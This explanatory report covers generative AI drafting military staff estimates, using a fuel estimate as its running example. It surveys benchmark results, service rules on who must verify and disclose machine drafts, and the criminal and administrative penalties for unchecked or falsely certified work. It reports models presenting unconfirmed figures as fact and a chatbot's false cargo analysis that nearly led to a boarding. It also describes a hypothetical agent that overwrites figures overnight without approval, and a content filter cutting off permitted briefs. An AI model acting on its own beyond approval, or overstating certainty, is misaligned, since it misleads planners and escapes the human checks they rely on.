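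In a second exercise, about a Chinese cyberattack, Donovan's output never mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf argue from this that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. The example is too weak to support that conclusion, since the students also overlooked Taiwan and their materials didn't mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The resource mistake is more informative because newer models also had trouble with resources in a larger test.

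### Testing models on mission analysis

In October 2026 Scale AI published *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which gave twenty models invented crises and asked for the brief that a staff writes at the end of mission analysis. Each of the ten scenarios came with ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries and running estimates. Some of the reporting was unconfirmed, and some figures conflicted. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for what the briefs should contain and which mistakes they should avoid.

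The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Briefs from the main group of sixteen models met 58 percent of the requirements whose answer appeared in a single document, 49 percent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 percent of those that required a judgment no document stated. Having the models reason more before answering made little difference.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues classified at least 60 percent of the unmet requirements as outright omissions and under 2 percent as incorrect or unsupported content. In one scenario, a table named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners," even though it cited the table three times. The briefs also made three to five of the specific mistakes the experts had listed, about two of them critical. A common mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

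The low figure for incorrect content does not contradict the experience at Fort Polk, because another language model graded the briefs against the requirements without seeing the source documents. It could not detect an invented checkpoint that no requirement mentioned. MA-Bench therefore measures omissions well but is a poor test for invented content.

The 62 percent score also lacks a human baseline, because no planners wrote briefs for the study. Nobody knows what a trained staff would score, let alone a tired one with twelve hours. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a human planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief. Experts also disagree about quality. Four qualified planners graded the same 190 items and split evenly on 26. The grading model agreed with the majority on 78 percent of the rest.

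One model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, failed in a way that a staff would at least notice, because its content filter cut off nine briefs mid-sentence, including every brief for one scenario.

### The fuel estimate, part by part

A model can now draft the parts of an estimate that restate what others have written. In MA-Bench, models did best on the limits imposed by higher headquarters, meeting 72 percent of the requirements, and on the higher headquarters' mission, meeting 66 percent. The Fort Polk captains also found the tools faster and less error-prone than officers scanning a long order by hand. A G-4 can expect a draft to include most of the fuel information in the division's documents, but not necessarily all of it.

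The analysis of forces and resources, the core of the G-4's work, came out at 41 percent. This analysis includes the truck-availability rate. Brigade fuel reports don't mention that a quarter of the trucks may be out of service, so the drafter has to add that to the estimate. The captain can help by giving the model the Army's planning factors along with the reports. The model then has to apply a stated number rather than identify that one is needed, and models handle stated facts better, though far from perfectly.

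Drafts are weakest in the sections of an estimate that deal with future decisions. Models met 38 percent of the requirements about decision points and 31 percent of those about the information a commander will need. In a fuel estimate, these sections would cover when to halt the advance if the tankers are late, and which report to wait for before committing the second brigade. The Nellis results suggest that software can propose workable options for a narrow problem with well-prepared data. No published trial has shown the same for a division's logistics recommendation.

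Drafts also fail to preserve uncertainty. In 44 percent of cases, models made the mistake the experts had warned of on the part of the MA-Bench brief that lists known facts. In a fuel estimate, a brigade's unconfirmed report of 200,000 gallons could become 200,000 gallons on hand. The arithmetic after that may be correct, so to find the mistake, the captain has to go back to the brigade's report, where the figure is still marked "unconfirmed".

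## Whom do current rules on generative AI hold accountable for a draft?

The American armed forces' public rules on generative AI mostly hold the "user" accountable for a draft and say that person should verify it. None of them defines "user". This causes little trouble when one captain writes a prompt, checks the result and sends it on, but several people normally work on an estimate, so it can be unclear which of them is the user. British and Australian rules call for accountable people throughout an AI system's life. They cover more officers but leave it less clear who has to check a particular page.

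### The Marine Corps and the Army

On January 21, 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its standard platform for generative AI. The message announcing this, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026; MARADMIN 018/26), holds the user "accountable for any products derived from the system." It warns that the tools may produce inaccurate, biased or incomplete information, and it makes all personnel responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying" any output from GenAI.mil before they use it for official purposes.

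The duty to verify therefore applies to more people than accountability does. A major who pastes a captain's machine draft into a briefing is using the output officially and has to verify it. But the major may never have logged in, and so may not count as "the user".

The message is in force and replaced one from 2024, but it has limits that matter for estimates. GenAI.mil was not yet approved for classified information, and a fuel estimate for a real attack would normally be classified. The Marine Corps planned to extend the platform to classified networks but gave no date. The sentence on verification mentions only GenAI.mil, although Marines could keep using other approved tools.

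Older guidance fills most of this gap. The U.S. Marine Corps issued its *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NAVMC 5239.1) on December 4, 2024, to apply throughout the service until replaced, and still cites it. Under it, users are responsible for what they enter, for output they accept, and for products and decisions made with AI's help. They "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use." The word "should" is weaker than the 2026 wording, which makes verification everyone's responsibility, although Breaking Defense's *Distrust and verify* called the 2024 sentence a mandate.

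Neither document explains what counts as verifying. A captain who compares each fuel figure with the brigades' reports has verified the draft in some sense, and one who rereads it for anything odd arguably has too.

Much of the Marine guidance repeats the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, which Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed on June 27, 2024. The Marines left out its statement that users are "not inherently responsible for Gen AI tool output," although they are responsible for products and decisions made with its assistance. The distinction is reasonable. If a model invents a fuel depot, a captain has done nothing wrong by reading the output, but is responsible for the error once it appears in the estimate. The Army also gives users "sole responsibility" for the step in between, the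 decision to accept the output.

The Army memorandum also remains in effect until the Army replaces it or incorporates it into a regulation. The Army does not appear to have published a replacement, although it promised to review the guidance every year and has since gained access to GenAI.mil.

A second memorandum from Garciga, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), requires the owners of AI systems and applications to capture prompts, outputs and later revisions, decide which of them are official records, and keep those. The captain therefore does not have to save the conversation. After a bad fuel estimate, such records could show that the captain never gave the model a truck-availability rate, but not whether the captain checked the answer on paper or what the major later changed in a word processor.

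### A limit on replacing one's own analysis

The Army and Marine Corps rules allow a model to do the analysis and an officer to check it afterwards. Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a policy letter signed on June 1, 2026, is stricter. It forbids the university's students, faculty and staff to use generated content in place of their "own foundational analysis, critical thought, or expression." They may use a model to improve the structure, clarity, grammar and style of their original work. Under this rule, a captain could work out whether there is enough fuel for the attack and have a model tidy the paragraphs, but could not give the model the brigades' reports and forward its conclusion.

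The line is hard to apply because the university also encourages its staff to use the tools to synthesize information and analyze data. Working out what a set of fuel reports implies counts as both, and it is also the foundational analysis.

The university is more specific about verification than the Marine Corps as a whole. It requires staff to check all generated content against doctrine and policy, and says AI must never be the "sole source" of truth behind an administrative decision. Checking a fuel estimate against planning guides could expose a missing availability rate, but it would not expose a brigade's false report of fuel on hand, because the guides don't list a brigade's current stocks.

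The letter applies only to the university. Its ban on replacing one's own analysis with generative AI no longer covers a captain who graduates and joins a division staff, even though a mistake there could leave real tanks without fuel.

### The rest of the Pentagon

The Pentagon also has department-wide guidance on generative AI, but much of it is not public. DefenseScoop reported that the 2023 interim guidance was for internal use only, though a spokesperson said it emphasized the role of users, senior leaders and commanders. Authorized personnel can obtain a July 2024 memorandum on "guidelines and guardrails" by written request. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office later published a toolkit to help apply the memorandum, announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

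The Air Force also keeps its guidance on generative AI behind a login. The Department of the Air Force's public list of policies says a guide to writing prompts is meant for "non-combat workflow optimization" and not for real-time decisions in military operations. This limits the guide's purpose but does not forbid drafting an estimate with a model. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officer, appears to have no public rule of its own on machine drafts.

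Federal News Network reported that a 2023 Navy memorandum held an organization's leadership accountable for violations and unintended consequences that users caused with language models. It is unclear whether the memorandum still applies to Marines. The Marine Corps listed it as superseded in December 2024, but its January 2026 message cited as an authority Navy guidance with the same date as the memorandum.

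The most detailed public department-wide rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers press releases and similar work. It has applied to all the services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands since July 28, 2025. Before using generative AI to produce information for the public, an organization must have a plan that specifies who will review and verify the output. Reviewers may have to confirm that statements are correctly sourced and still current. In July 2026 the National Guard Bureau added its own memorandum for public affairs. Peck (2026) reports in *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs* that using AI does not change the staff's responsibility for accuracy.

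The department's instruction explicitly excludes everything except public affairs. It requires a headquarters to decide in advance who will check a machine-written press release about an attack, but not who will check a machine-written fuel estimate for the same attack.

The Pentagon also has too few people overseeing these rules. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found workforce and collaboration problems in the Pentagon's efforts to put responsible AI into practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026.

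### Britain, Australia and NATO

The British directive, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), comes closest to naming staff estimates. It lists tools for developing courses of action and planning logistics as within its scope. It exempts common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when their output carries little risk, though users remain responsible for checking that output. A British captain who drafted a fuel estimate in Copilot could hardly rely on that exemption, because a wrong estimate might stall an attack.

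The ministry holds that the behavior of an AI system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder." Those who govern the system must identify who is responsible at each level, including for the correctness of its training data, and who is ultimately accountable for each agreed use. Each major organization in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. That officer answers for how the organization handles AI in general and would not normally see a division's fuel figures.

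The ministry's directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice, which makes it easier to enforce than the American memoranda. But its cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state," because some supporting tools did not exist yet.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for the actions, outcomes and decisions of any function that uses AI. When an AI system passes from one Accountable Officer to another, for example from the buyers to the force that will use it, the department must document the handover. All other officials remain accountable for their own contributions. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are managers and sponsors of military capabilities and the authorities that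 approve designs. The examples do not include staff officers who prepare estimates, so these officers would be accountable for their own contributions, like other officials.

NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as closely aligned with Britain's. In 2024 a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A certificate could give a headquarters some confidence in a planning tool, but it would not specify which officer had to check the brigade's fuel report.

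### Who has to say that a model wrote it?

An officer can take special care over a machine draft only if someone discloses that a machine drafted it. Under the British rule, which is the firmest, products such as documents and images "must clearly state" that AI helped produce them. When the risk is high, the person who owns the decision's risk should also be able to find out how the AI was developed, used and assured. The ministry followed its own rule in JSP 936, whose foreword discloses that people and AI produced the cover page and foreword together.

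The U.S. Marine Corps makes users responsible for labeling any document that a model wrote in whole or in part, while the U.S. Army says only that they "should" do so. Both services let the user decide whether to add a citation, so the label can be very brief. "Prepared with GenAI" would probably satisfy either service, but the chief of staff could not tell from it whether a model corrected the punctuation or concluded that the fuel would last.

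Marine Corps University asks students to cite text they borrow directly from a model and to disclose other uses. Only the U.S. Department of Defense's public affairs instruction requires a notice to include the extent of AI use and confirmation that people reviewed the material. It also requires staff who repost an item on official accounts to keep its AI notice. A similar practice would be useful for estimates, because staff can easily copy a line such as "Fuel supports the attack at moderate risk" onto the commander's slide without the label on the original page.

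The public American rules on generative AI are general ones that apply to operational estimates, courses of action and orders without addressing them specifically. Classified rules or a division's own standing procedures may be more exact.

### One fuel estimate and four contributors

Suppose a captain has a model draft the fuel estimate. According to the draft, the truck company can lift 300,000 gallons a day "if every truck runs." A major shortens the draft, deleting those four words, and the chief of staff forwards the result to the commander. At three in the morning, an automated agent, a program that carries out tasks without a new request each time, replaces the fuel-on-hand figure with one from a brigade's latest report. Each organization's rules apply to these contributors as follows.

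| Rule | Captain prompts | Major edits | Chief of staff forwards | Agent refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Marine Corps, 2026 | Must verify; accountable as the user | Must verify output; unclear whether a user | Must verify output; unclear whether a user | No person specified |
| U.S. Marine Corps and U.S. Army, 2024 | Responsible for accepted output and the product; should verify | Responsible if a "system user" | Responsible if a "system user" | Nobody has accepted the new figure |
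| U.S. Army, 2025 | System owner keeps the exchange | No duty for edits made outside the system | No duty for forwarding | System owner keeps the exchange |
| Marine Corps University | Must do the basic analysis; staff must verify | Same, if working with the model | No separate duty for forwarding | Defines agents but sets no separate duty |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Must disclose AI use | Must keep the disclosure | Can see that AI was involved | Must re-examine control if the use has changed |
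| Australian Department of Defence | Accountable for the prompt and draft | Accountable for the edit | Accountable for forwarding | Accountable Officer answers for the function |

The captain's accountability is harder to judge when the major makes the mistake. The model's sentence was accurate, and the captain could have verified it perfectly, but the major's deletion turned it into a false assurance. Under the 2026 Marine message, the captain is still accountable for "any products derived from the system," although the duty to verify the model's output does not clearly extend to words the major took out. The Australian rule is better because it makes the major accountable for the edit. Holding the captain accountable would be fair only if the captain saw the edited version and let it go forward.

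It is also unclear whether the chief of staff is a "user." Read broadly, the term covers anyone who relies on the output, including the chief, while a narrow reading covers only people who operate the software. The broad reading fits the Army and Marine wording about "products and decisions," but it would also make the commander a user, because the commander makes the decision. On the narrow reading, an officer could avoid being a user by having a captain type the prompts. The UK Ministry of Defence avoids some of this uncertainty when it designs a system by including among the users people who come into contact with the system or are affected by it.

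American headquarters could settle the question themselves. The Army and the Marine Corps make commands responsible for identifying their developers, system owners and system users. A division could list the major and the chief of staff as users of any estimate they edit or forward. Until it does, both officers still have the older duty to give the commander sound advice, so an unclear definition in a technology memorandum does not excuse them.

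The largest gap in the rules concerns the agent. Under the 2024 rules, a user becomes responsible by accepting output, but nobody accepts the agent's update when it is made at three in the morning. The captain may have accepted future updates in advance by switching the agent on, but neither service has addressed that possibility. Both services expect developers and system owners to let users accept or reject output. An agent that overwrites an estimate without asking seems to fall short of this, which would put some of the fault on whoever built or installed it. Developers' responsibility for providing that choice does not extend to knowing how much fuel the brigade has.

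The U.S. Marine Corps listed agents among GenAI.mil's planned features in January 2026 but added no rule for them. The British directive requires those in charge to re-examine human control and the lines of accountability whenever a system's use changes. Moving from drafts on request to unattended updates would surely be such a change. The reviewers would then have to name an accountable person or require the agent to wait for someone to approve each new figure.

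### Verify everything, and use it every day

Pentagon leaders have pressed everyone to use generative AI tools. In the email that launched GenAI.mil, Hegseth wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day," according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). The site reminds users to double-check everything it provides. By June 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was encouraging its use, and officials were boasting of using AI for reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

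An officer can follow both instructions by using a model every day and checking everything it writes, but both tasks draw on the same working hours, and none of the public rules sets aside time for checking. Suppose the captain needs 40 minutes to write the fuel estimate unaided. If the model writes it in one minute and proper verification takes 45, using the model takes six minutes longer. The captain can then save time only by checking less, which the rules forbid or at least discourage.

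The department's strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," a line Marine Corps University quotes in its policy letter. The line is about adopting AI across the department and does not permit an officer to forward an unchecked estimate. But a chief of staff who hears it often may be less patient with a captain who wants another half hour to check an estimate.

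Use is also much easier to count than verification. A senior official announced that GenAI.mil had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). No comparable public figure exists for how many drafts those users checked, and login records could not show this.

Hegseth's message calls for daily use of generative AI but does not require a model to draft any particular product. A captain who uses a model for an award nomination and writes the fuel estimate without one has followed the instruction. Commanders can support that choice because the U.S. Army, while discouraging them from banning the tools, asks them to encourage only "appropriate use cases."

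## What penalties can a staff officer face for a wrong or unchecked estimate?

A court-martial can convict an American staff officer who forwards a bad fuel estimate unread, but a reprimand or a poor evaluation is much more likely. An officer who checks the estimate carefully and still misses an error has usually committed no offense. Lying carries the heaviest penalties, and an officer who falsely claims to have checked a draft risks up to five years in prison, even if the fuel figure turns out to be right. International law adds duties for officers who plan attacks, but the staff officers convicted of war crimes after the Second World War were convicted of more than careless drafting.

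### Dereliction of duty

The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal code that Congress enacted for the American armed forces. Its Article 92 punishes anyone who "is derelict in the performance of his duties" and says no more about what that means. The President fills in the details through the Manual for Courts-Martial, whose 2024 edition is current, according to the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Current Publications*. The Manual's chapter on offenses, in the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Part IV Punitive Articles*, requires prosecutors to prove three things:

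- The officer had certain duties.
- The officer knew of those duties or reasonably should have known.
- The officer failed in them willfully, through neglect, or through culpable inefficiency, meaning inefficiency without a reasonable excuse.

A duty can come from a regulation, an order, a unit's standing procedures or the custom of the service. This range of sources helps prosecutors because the Marine Corps' 2024 guidance on generative AI says only that users "should" verify a model's output, and a G-4 section's own procedures could supply the duty instead. To prove that an officer should have known of the duty, prosecutors can use training manuals or testimony from people who have held similar posts. A former G-4 could testify that any competent logistics officer asks how many trucks are running, and the Army's planning factor of 75 percent availability would support that testimony.

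Neglect means taking less care than "a reasonably prudent person" would have taken in the same circumstances, including the time available. A captain with ten minutes before the briefing is not legally required to do an hour's checking, but a prudent captain might still take a minute to tell the chief of staff that nobody has checked the figures.

The Manual also excuses ineptitude. Its example is a recruit who tries earnestly throughout rifle training but fails to qualify. A captain with no training in language models who works through the draft honestly but doesn't know what to look for is in a similar position. The excuse is for people who tried, so it would not help a captain who never opened the draft.

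Negligence is enough to convict a U.S. service member of dereliction of duty. The defendant in *United States v. Blanks* challenged that rule, since criminal law usually requires more than ordinary carelessness. In 2017, in a hazing case called *Haverty*, the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the military's highest court, had required at least recklessness for violating an Army regulation. In 2018 it declined to extend that requirement to dereliction. *United States v. Blanks* explains that military law had recognized negligent dereliction since the Uniform Code of Military Justice began, and that the trial judge had been right to tell the jury that negligence was enough. The rule is harsh by civilian standards, but the offense consists of failing to take care, and an armed force gives people duties whose neglect can kill others. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 similarly makes it an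 offense to perform any duty negligently.

Article 92 also covers disobedience. Violating a general regulation carries up to two years' confinement, and the charge may look easier because prosecutors don't have to prove that the officer knew of the regulation. But a general regulation must come from the President, a department's secretary or a sufficiently senior commander, and under the Manual, regulations that offer only general guidelines or advice may not be enforceable this way. The Army's 2024 memorandum on generative AI is probably a poor basis for a prosecution, because it is presented as guidance and the Army's chief information officer signed it. The Marine Corps' 2026 message is firmer, but it doesn't specify what verifying involves.

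A division could remove most of the doubt by ordering its staff to apply the truck-availability rate in every fuel estimate. A captain who knew of the order and ignored it would face up to six months' confinement.

### False official statements

Article 107 covers anyone who, "with intent to deceive," signs a false official document or makes another false official statement "knowing it to be false" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Art. 107. False official statements; false swearing*, 2021). Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the statement was official and false, and that the officer knew it was false at the time and meant to deceive someone.

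A statement is official if an officer makes it in the line of duty, so a fuel estimate, a briefing and an email to the chief of staff would all count. The statement doesn't have to concern anything important, although a lie about something important is better evidence of an intent to deceive. An honest but mistaken belief that the statement was true is a defense, so a captain who forwards a machine draft containing an invented fuel depot, believing the depot exists, has not committed this offense.

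Article 107 requires proof of knowledge and intent, its two hardest elements to prove, but some advice to service members leaves them out. *Generative AI at the DoW*, an article from Tully Legal, a law firm that defends service members, warns them that "it's your signature on that paper" and that they are liable for false information a model puts there. It lists Article 107 among the possible charges when a model hallucinates, without mentioning either element. The warning does describe accountability accurately, and it may hold for dereliction.

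The firm's main example is more convincing. An executive officer, asked to write a weekly report using GenAI.mil, puts classified information into the prompt. The site handled only unclassified material when it opened, so a captain who pasted a classified fuel estimate into it could have been in more trouble for doing that than for any error the model made.

A captain might also deliberately avoid finding out whether an estimate is wrong. American courts sometimes treat this as knowledge, but usually only when the person already believed that the fact was very likely true. A captain who suspects that the 300,000-gallon figure is wrong and decides not to open the guide risks being treated as having known. One who assumes that the model is right, as most people in a hurry would, is careless but probably not lying.

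The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice gives these maximum punishments:

| Offense | Longest confinement | Other maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Dereliction through neglect or culpable inefficiency | 3 months | Loss of two-thirds of pay for 3 months |
| The same, resulting in death or grievous bodily harm | 18 months | Bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay |
| Willful dereliction | 6 months | Bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay |
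| The same, resulting in death or grievous bodily harm | 2 years | Dishonorable discharge, loss of all pay |
| False official statement | 5 years | Dishonorable discharge, loss of all pay |

An officer can therefore be imprisoned twenty times as long for a lie as for simple neglect. Instead of the discharges in the table, officers face dismissal by a general court-martial, which amounts to a dishonorable discharge. Another rule in the Manual allows dismissal for any offense, so in theory a court could dismiss a captain for one negligent estimate.

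### Three captains and a fuel estimate

Suppose three captains in three divisions each have a model draft the fuel estimate, and each estimate turns out to be wrong.

A captain compares every figure with the brigades' reports and applies the availability rate, but one brigade has reported 200,000 gallons it doesn't have, and nothing in its report looks odd. The captain took reasonable care and is not derelict. The case would be harder if the captain had spent an hour on the brigades' figures but forgotten the availability rate. A prudent logistics officer would probably have remembered the rate, and the hour spent on other figures doesn't change that, but a defense lawyer would point out that the captain was new to the job.

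A captain who forwards a machine-drafted estimate unread commits dereliction of duty through neglect if the section's procedures require a check. The dereliction is willful if the captain knew of the requirement and decided to skip the check. This is an offense even if the estimate is right, though nobody is likely to investigate an estimate that worked. If tanks run out of fuel and soldiers die, the maximum confinement rises to 18 months for neglect or two years for willful dereliction, but prosecutors must then prove that the missing check resulted in the deaths. That would be difficult because the G-4, the chief of staff, the commander and the enemy all acted between the draft and the deaths.

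The last captain doesn't check the draft either, but tells the chief of staff, "I've checked it against the brigades' reports." The captain knows this is false, and the obvious purpose of saying it is to make the chief of staff rely on the estimate. Because the false statement is about the check, the charge doesn't depend on whether the fuel lasts.

How easily the captain's statement can be proved false depends on its wording. A specific claim, such as having compared all the fuel figures with the 0200 reports, is easy to disprove. "I've reviewed it" is harder to disprove because it could honestly describe a quick read. Initials are vaguer still, and a prosecutor would first have to show what they were supposed to mean.

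Prosecutors have fewer grounds for charging an officer when an automated agent changes an estimate. If the agent changes the fuel conclusion overnight, no captain has made a statement about the new figure or neglected to read it before sending it. Any neglect would have occurred earlier, when someone switched the agent on without arranging for anyone to review its changes. The company that built the agent is not subject to the military code, and any claim against it would fall under civil law.

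### Reprimands, relief and evaluations

Most commanders could deal with a bad estimate without a court-martial. They can reprimand the officer in writing, relieve the officer of the post, or have the weakness noted in an evaluation. They can also impose nonjudicial punishment under Article 15, which allows penalties such as loss of pay without a trial. The findings of an Army administrative investigation need only be more likely true than not, while a court-martial conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

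Published lists of punishments show that even serious charges can end in penalties such as a reprimand or a partial loss of pay. Edwards Air Force Base's *Law Order 2025 Q4* describes a staff sergeant who forged a medical slip and missed duty, offenses that included a violation of Article 107. The commander imposed a partial loss of pay for two months, 30 days of extra duty, a reprimand and a suspended demotion. Maxwell Air Force Base's *Misconduct and Disciplinary Actions* lists a reprimand given to a master sergeant for dereliction. These lists are not a representative sample, and the people in both cases were enlisted.

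A reprimand does more harm to an officer because officers depend on promotion boards. An Army general who reprimands an officer decides whether the letter goes into a local file or the permanent record that those boards see. The Alaska Department of Military and Veterans Affairs' *Status of Discipline* lists both outcomes in one week of December 2025. A staff sergeant's reprimand for a false official statement went into the permanent record, and a lieutenant colonel's reprimand for "counterproductive leadership" went into a local file. A reprimand or suspension can effectively end a military career, according to AP's *Discipline handed out after hospital bombing*.

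An officer can receive an adverse evaluation without committing an offense. Ineptitude excuses the captain from a charge of dereliction, but it gives the G-4 good reason to write that the captain's estimates are unreliable or to give the job to someone else. For an officer who tried and failed, these are probably the main risks, and nobody outside the headquarters would normally hear about either.

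### Who received punishment after Kunduz

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130U gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 meters away. According to CENTCOM (2016), the American headquarters responsible for the region, human errors caused the attack, process and equipment failures compounded those errors, and fatigue contributed. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and concluded that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital.

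The investigation into the attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital identified 16 service members for possible discipline. They included a two-star general, the gunship's crew and Army special forces personnel, officials told the Anchorage Daily News (2016). The military suspended one officer from command, reprimanded seven people, sent six to counseling and ordered two to retrain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). None faced criminal charges. Commanders also sent five people out of Afghanistan and had boards review the flight certification of three aircrew members, according to CENTCOM.

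One of the errors was much like a staff officer's failure to check a draft. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody there noticed the match. A G-4 section makes the same kind of mistake if it has the guide with the 75 percent planning factor and doesn't apply it. The military withheld the names, so the published list of sanctions does not show what happened to whoever missed the match.

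The punishments were based on each person's own conduct. Doctrine made Campbell responsible for everything his command did, but he decided most of the sanctions and received none. In *Afghan Inquiry Slaps Wrists, Sidelines Justice*, Patricia Gossman of Human Rights Watch complained that the American military had "investigated itself and decided no crimes had been committed." Campbell did bring in three generals from outside Afghanistan to lead the inquiry, which answers part of her objection. A division investigating a failed fuel estimate would have a similar conflict of interest, because the commander who appoints the investigator may also have told the staff to produce the estimate in ten minutes with a language model.

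Investigators often fault both commanders and their advisers. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Navy's report called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," but also said that the ship's combat information center team, which tracks aircraft and advises the captain, could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* says the report mostly faulted that team for poor training and relying too much on technology.

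The penalties are less clear than the blame. The captain left his post in January 2025. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the report does not state whether the Navy fired him for cause. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy would not specify its other accountability actions. Members of the team may or may not have received reprimands.

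Blame also depends on whether a warning reached the commander. In February 2026, an American missile struck a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not share information. According to a July CNN report summarized by Libnanews (2026), senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. The commanders are at fault if they saw a warning and bypassed it, since the analyst had done the job, but more of the fault lies with the staff if nobody searched the system that held the analyst's note.

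### A false report about a Chinese ship

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a service member being sanctioned for forwarding unchecked AI text. Such cases may exist, since most reprimands and evaluations never become public.

The closest known incident took place in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report that circulated across the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific who had asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

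Armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which one source calls the report "entirely false." It is unclear from the account whether the military disciplined the analyst or anyone who passed the report on.

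A prosecutor would have a plausible case for negligent dereliction, because a reasonably prudent analyst would presumably ask someone who knows about cargo before reporting nuclear components on a Chinese ship, particularly during a war. The strength of the case would depend on the analyst's training and deadline, which are not public. Article 107 would not apply if the analyst believed the chatbot. The officers who circulated the report may also have had a duty to question it, and a fair investigation would examine what each of them could have seen.

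Courts-martial have dealt with deliberate misuse of AI. In early 2026 a military judge dismissed a West Point cadet from the Army for using AI to create a nude image of a woman (Army Times, *West Point cadet dismissed from Army after using AI*, 2026). The cadet, who pleaded guilty under an agreement, also received a reprimand, ten days' confinement and the loss of all pay. The case shows that the existing code can handle crimes committed with AI, but it does not indicate how a court would treat a captain who trusted a draft too much.

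### Planners and precautions in attack

The law of war also imposes a duty to check, regardless of a headquarters' own procedures. Part of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack." They must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

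The word "plan" covers staff officers, but some more clearly than others. The treaty defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, so an intelligence officer who describes a building as an empty barracks, or a planner who proposes shelling it, is helping to plan one. A captain who estimates fuel for an armored advance is less directly involved. However, Article 57 also requires constant care for civilians in military operations generally, which could matter if the estimate led to fuel tankers driving down a road full of refugees.

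Some governments worried about placing this burden on junior officers. When Switzerland joined the treaty, it declared that the duties would bind only commanders at battalion level and above, but it withdrew that reservation in 2005. Britain's statement on ratifying the treaty referred more broadly to commanders "and others responsible for planning." Britain also said that these people have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander's own reliance on an estimate would normally be judged by the same standard.

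Britain understands "feasible" to mean practicable given all the circumstances, military and humanitarian. A language model could raise this standard as well as lower it. If a model writes the target description in a minute and the attack is still three hours away, the planner has time to look at recent imagery. The law may then require checks that a busy staff could once have called impracticable.

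More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain, Australia, Canada, France and Germany. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are also outside it. The Pentagon's law of war manual still requires American officers to take feasible precautions when planning attacks, and most governments and lawyers regard the basic rules on precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

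Breaking Article 57 does not by itself make a planner a war criminal. The treaty's list of grave breaches, the violations that states must prosecute, includes attacks on civilians only when they are made willfully. Under the Red Cross commentary on the treaty, "willfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. After Kunduz, Campbell concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but CENTCOM did not call this a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts." On the Red Cross reading, CENTCOM's standard was too narrow, because a planner who sees a real danger that the building is a hospital and goes ahead anyway may also be guilty. A planner who never thought about the danger would usually not be guilty on either standard.

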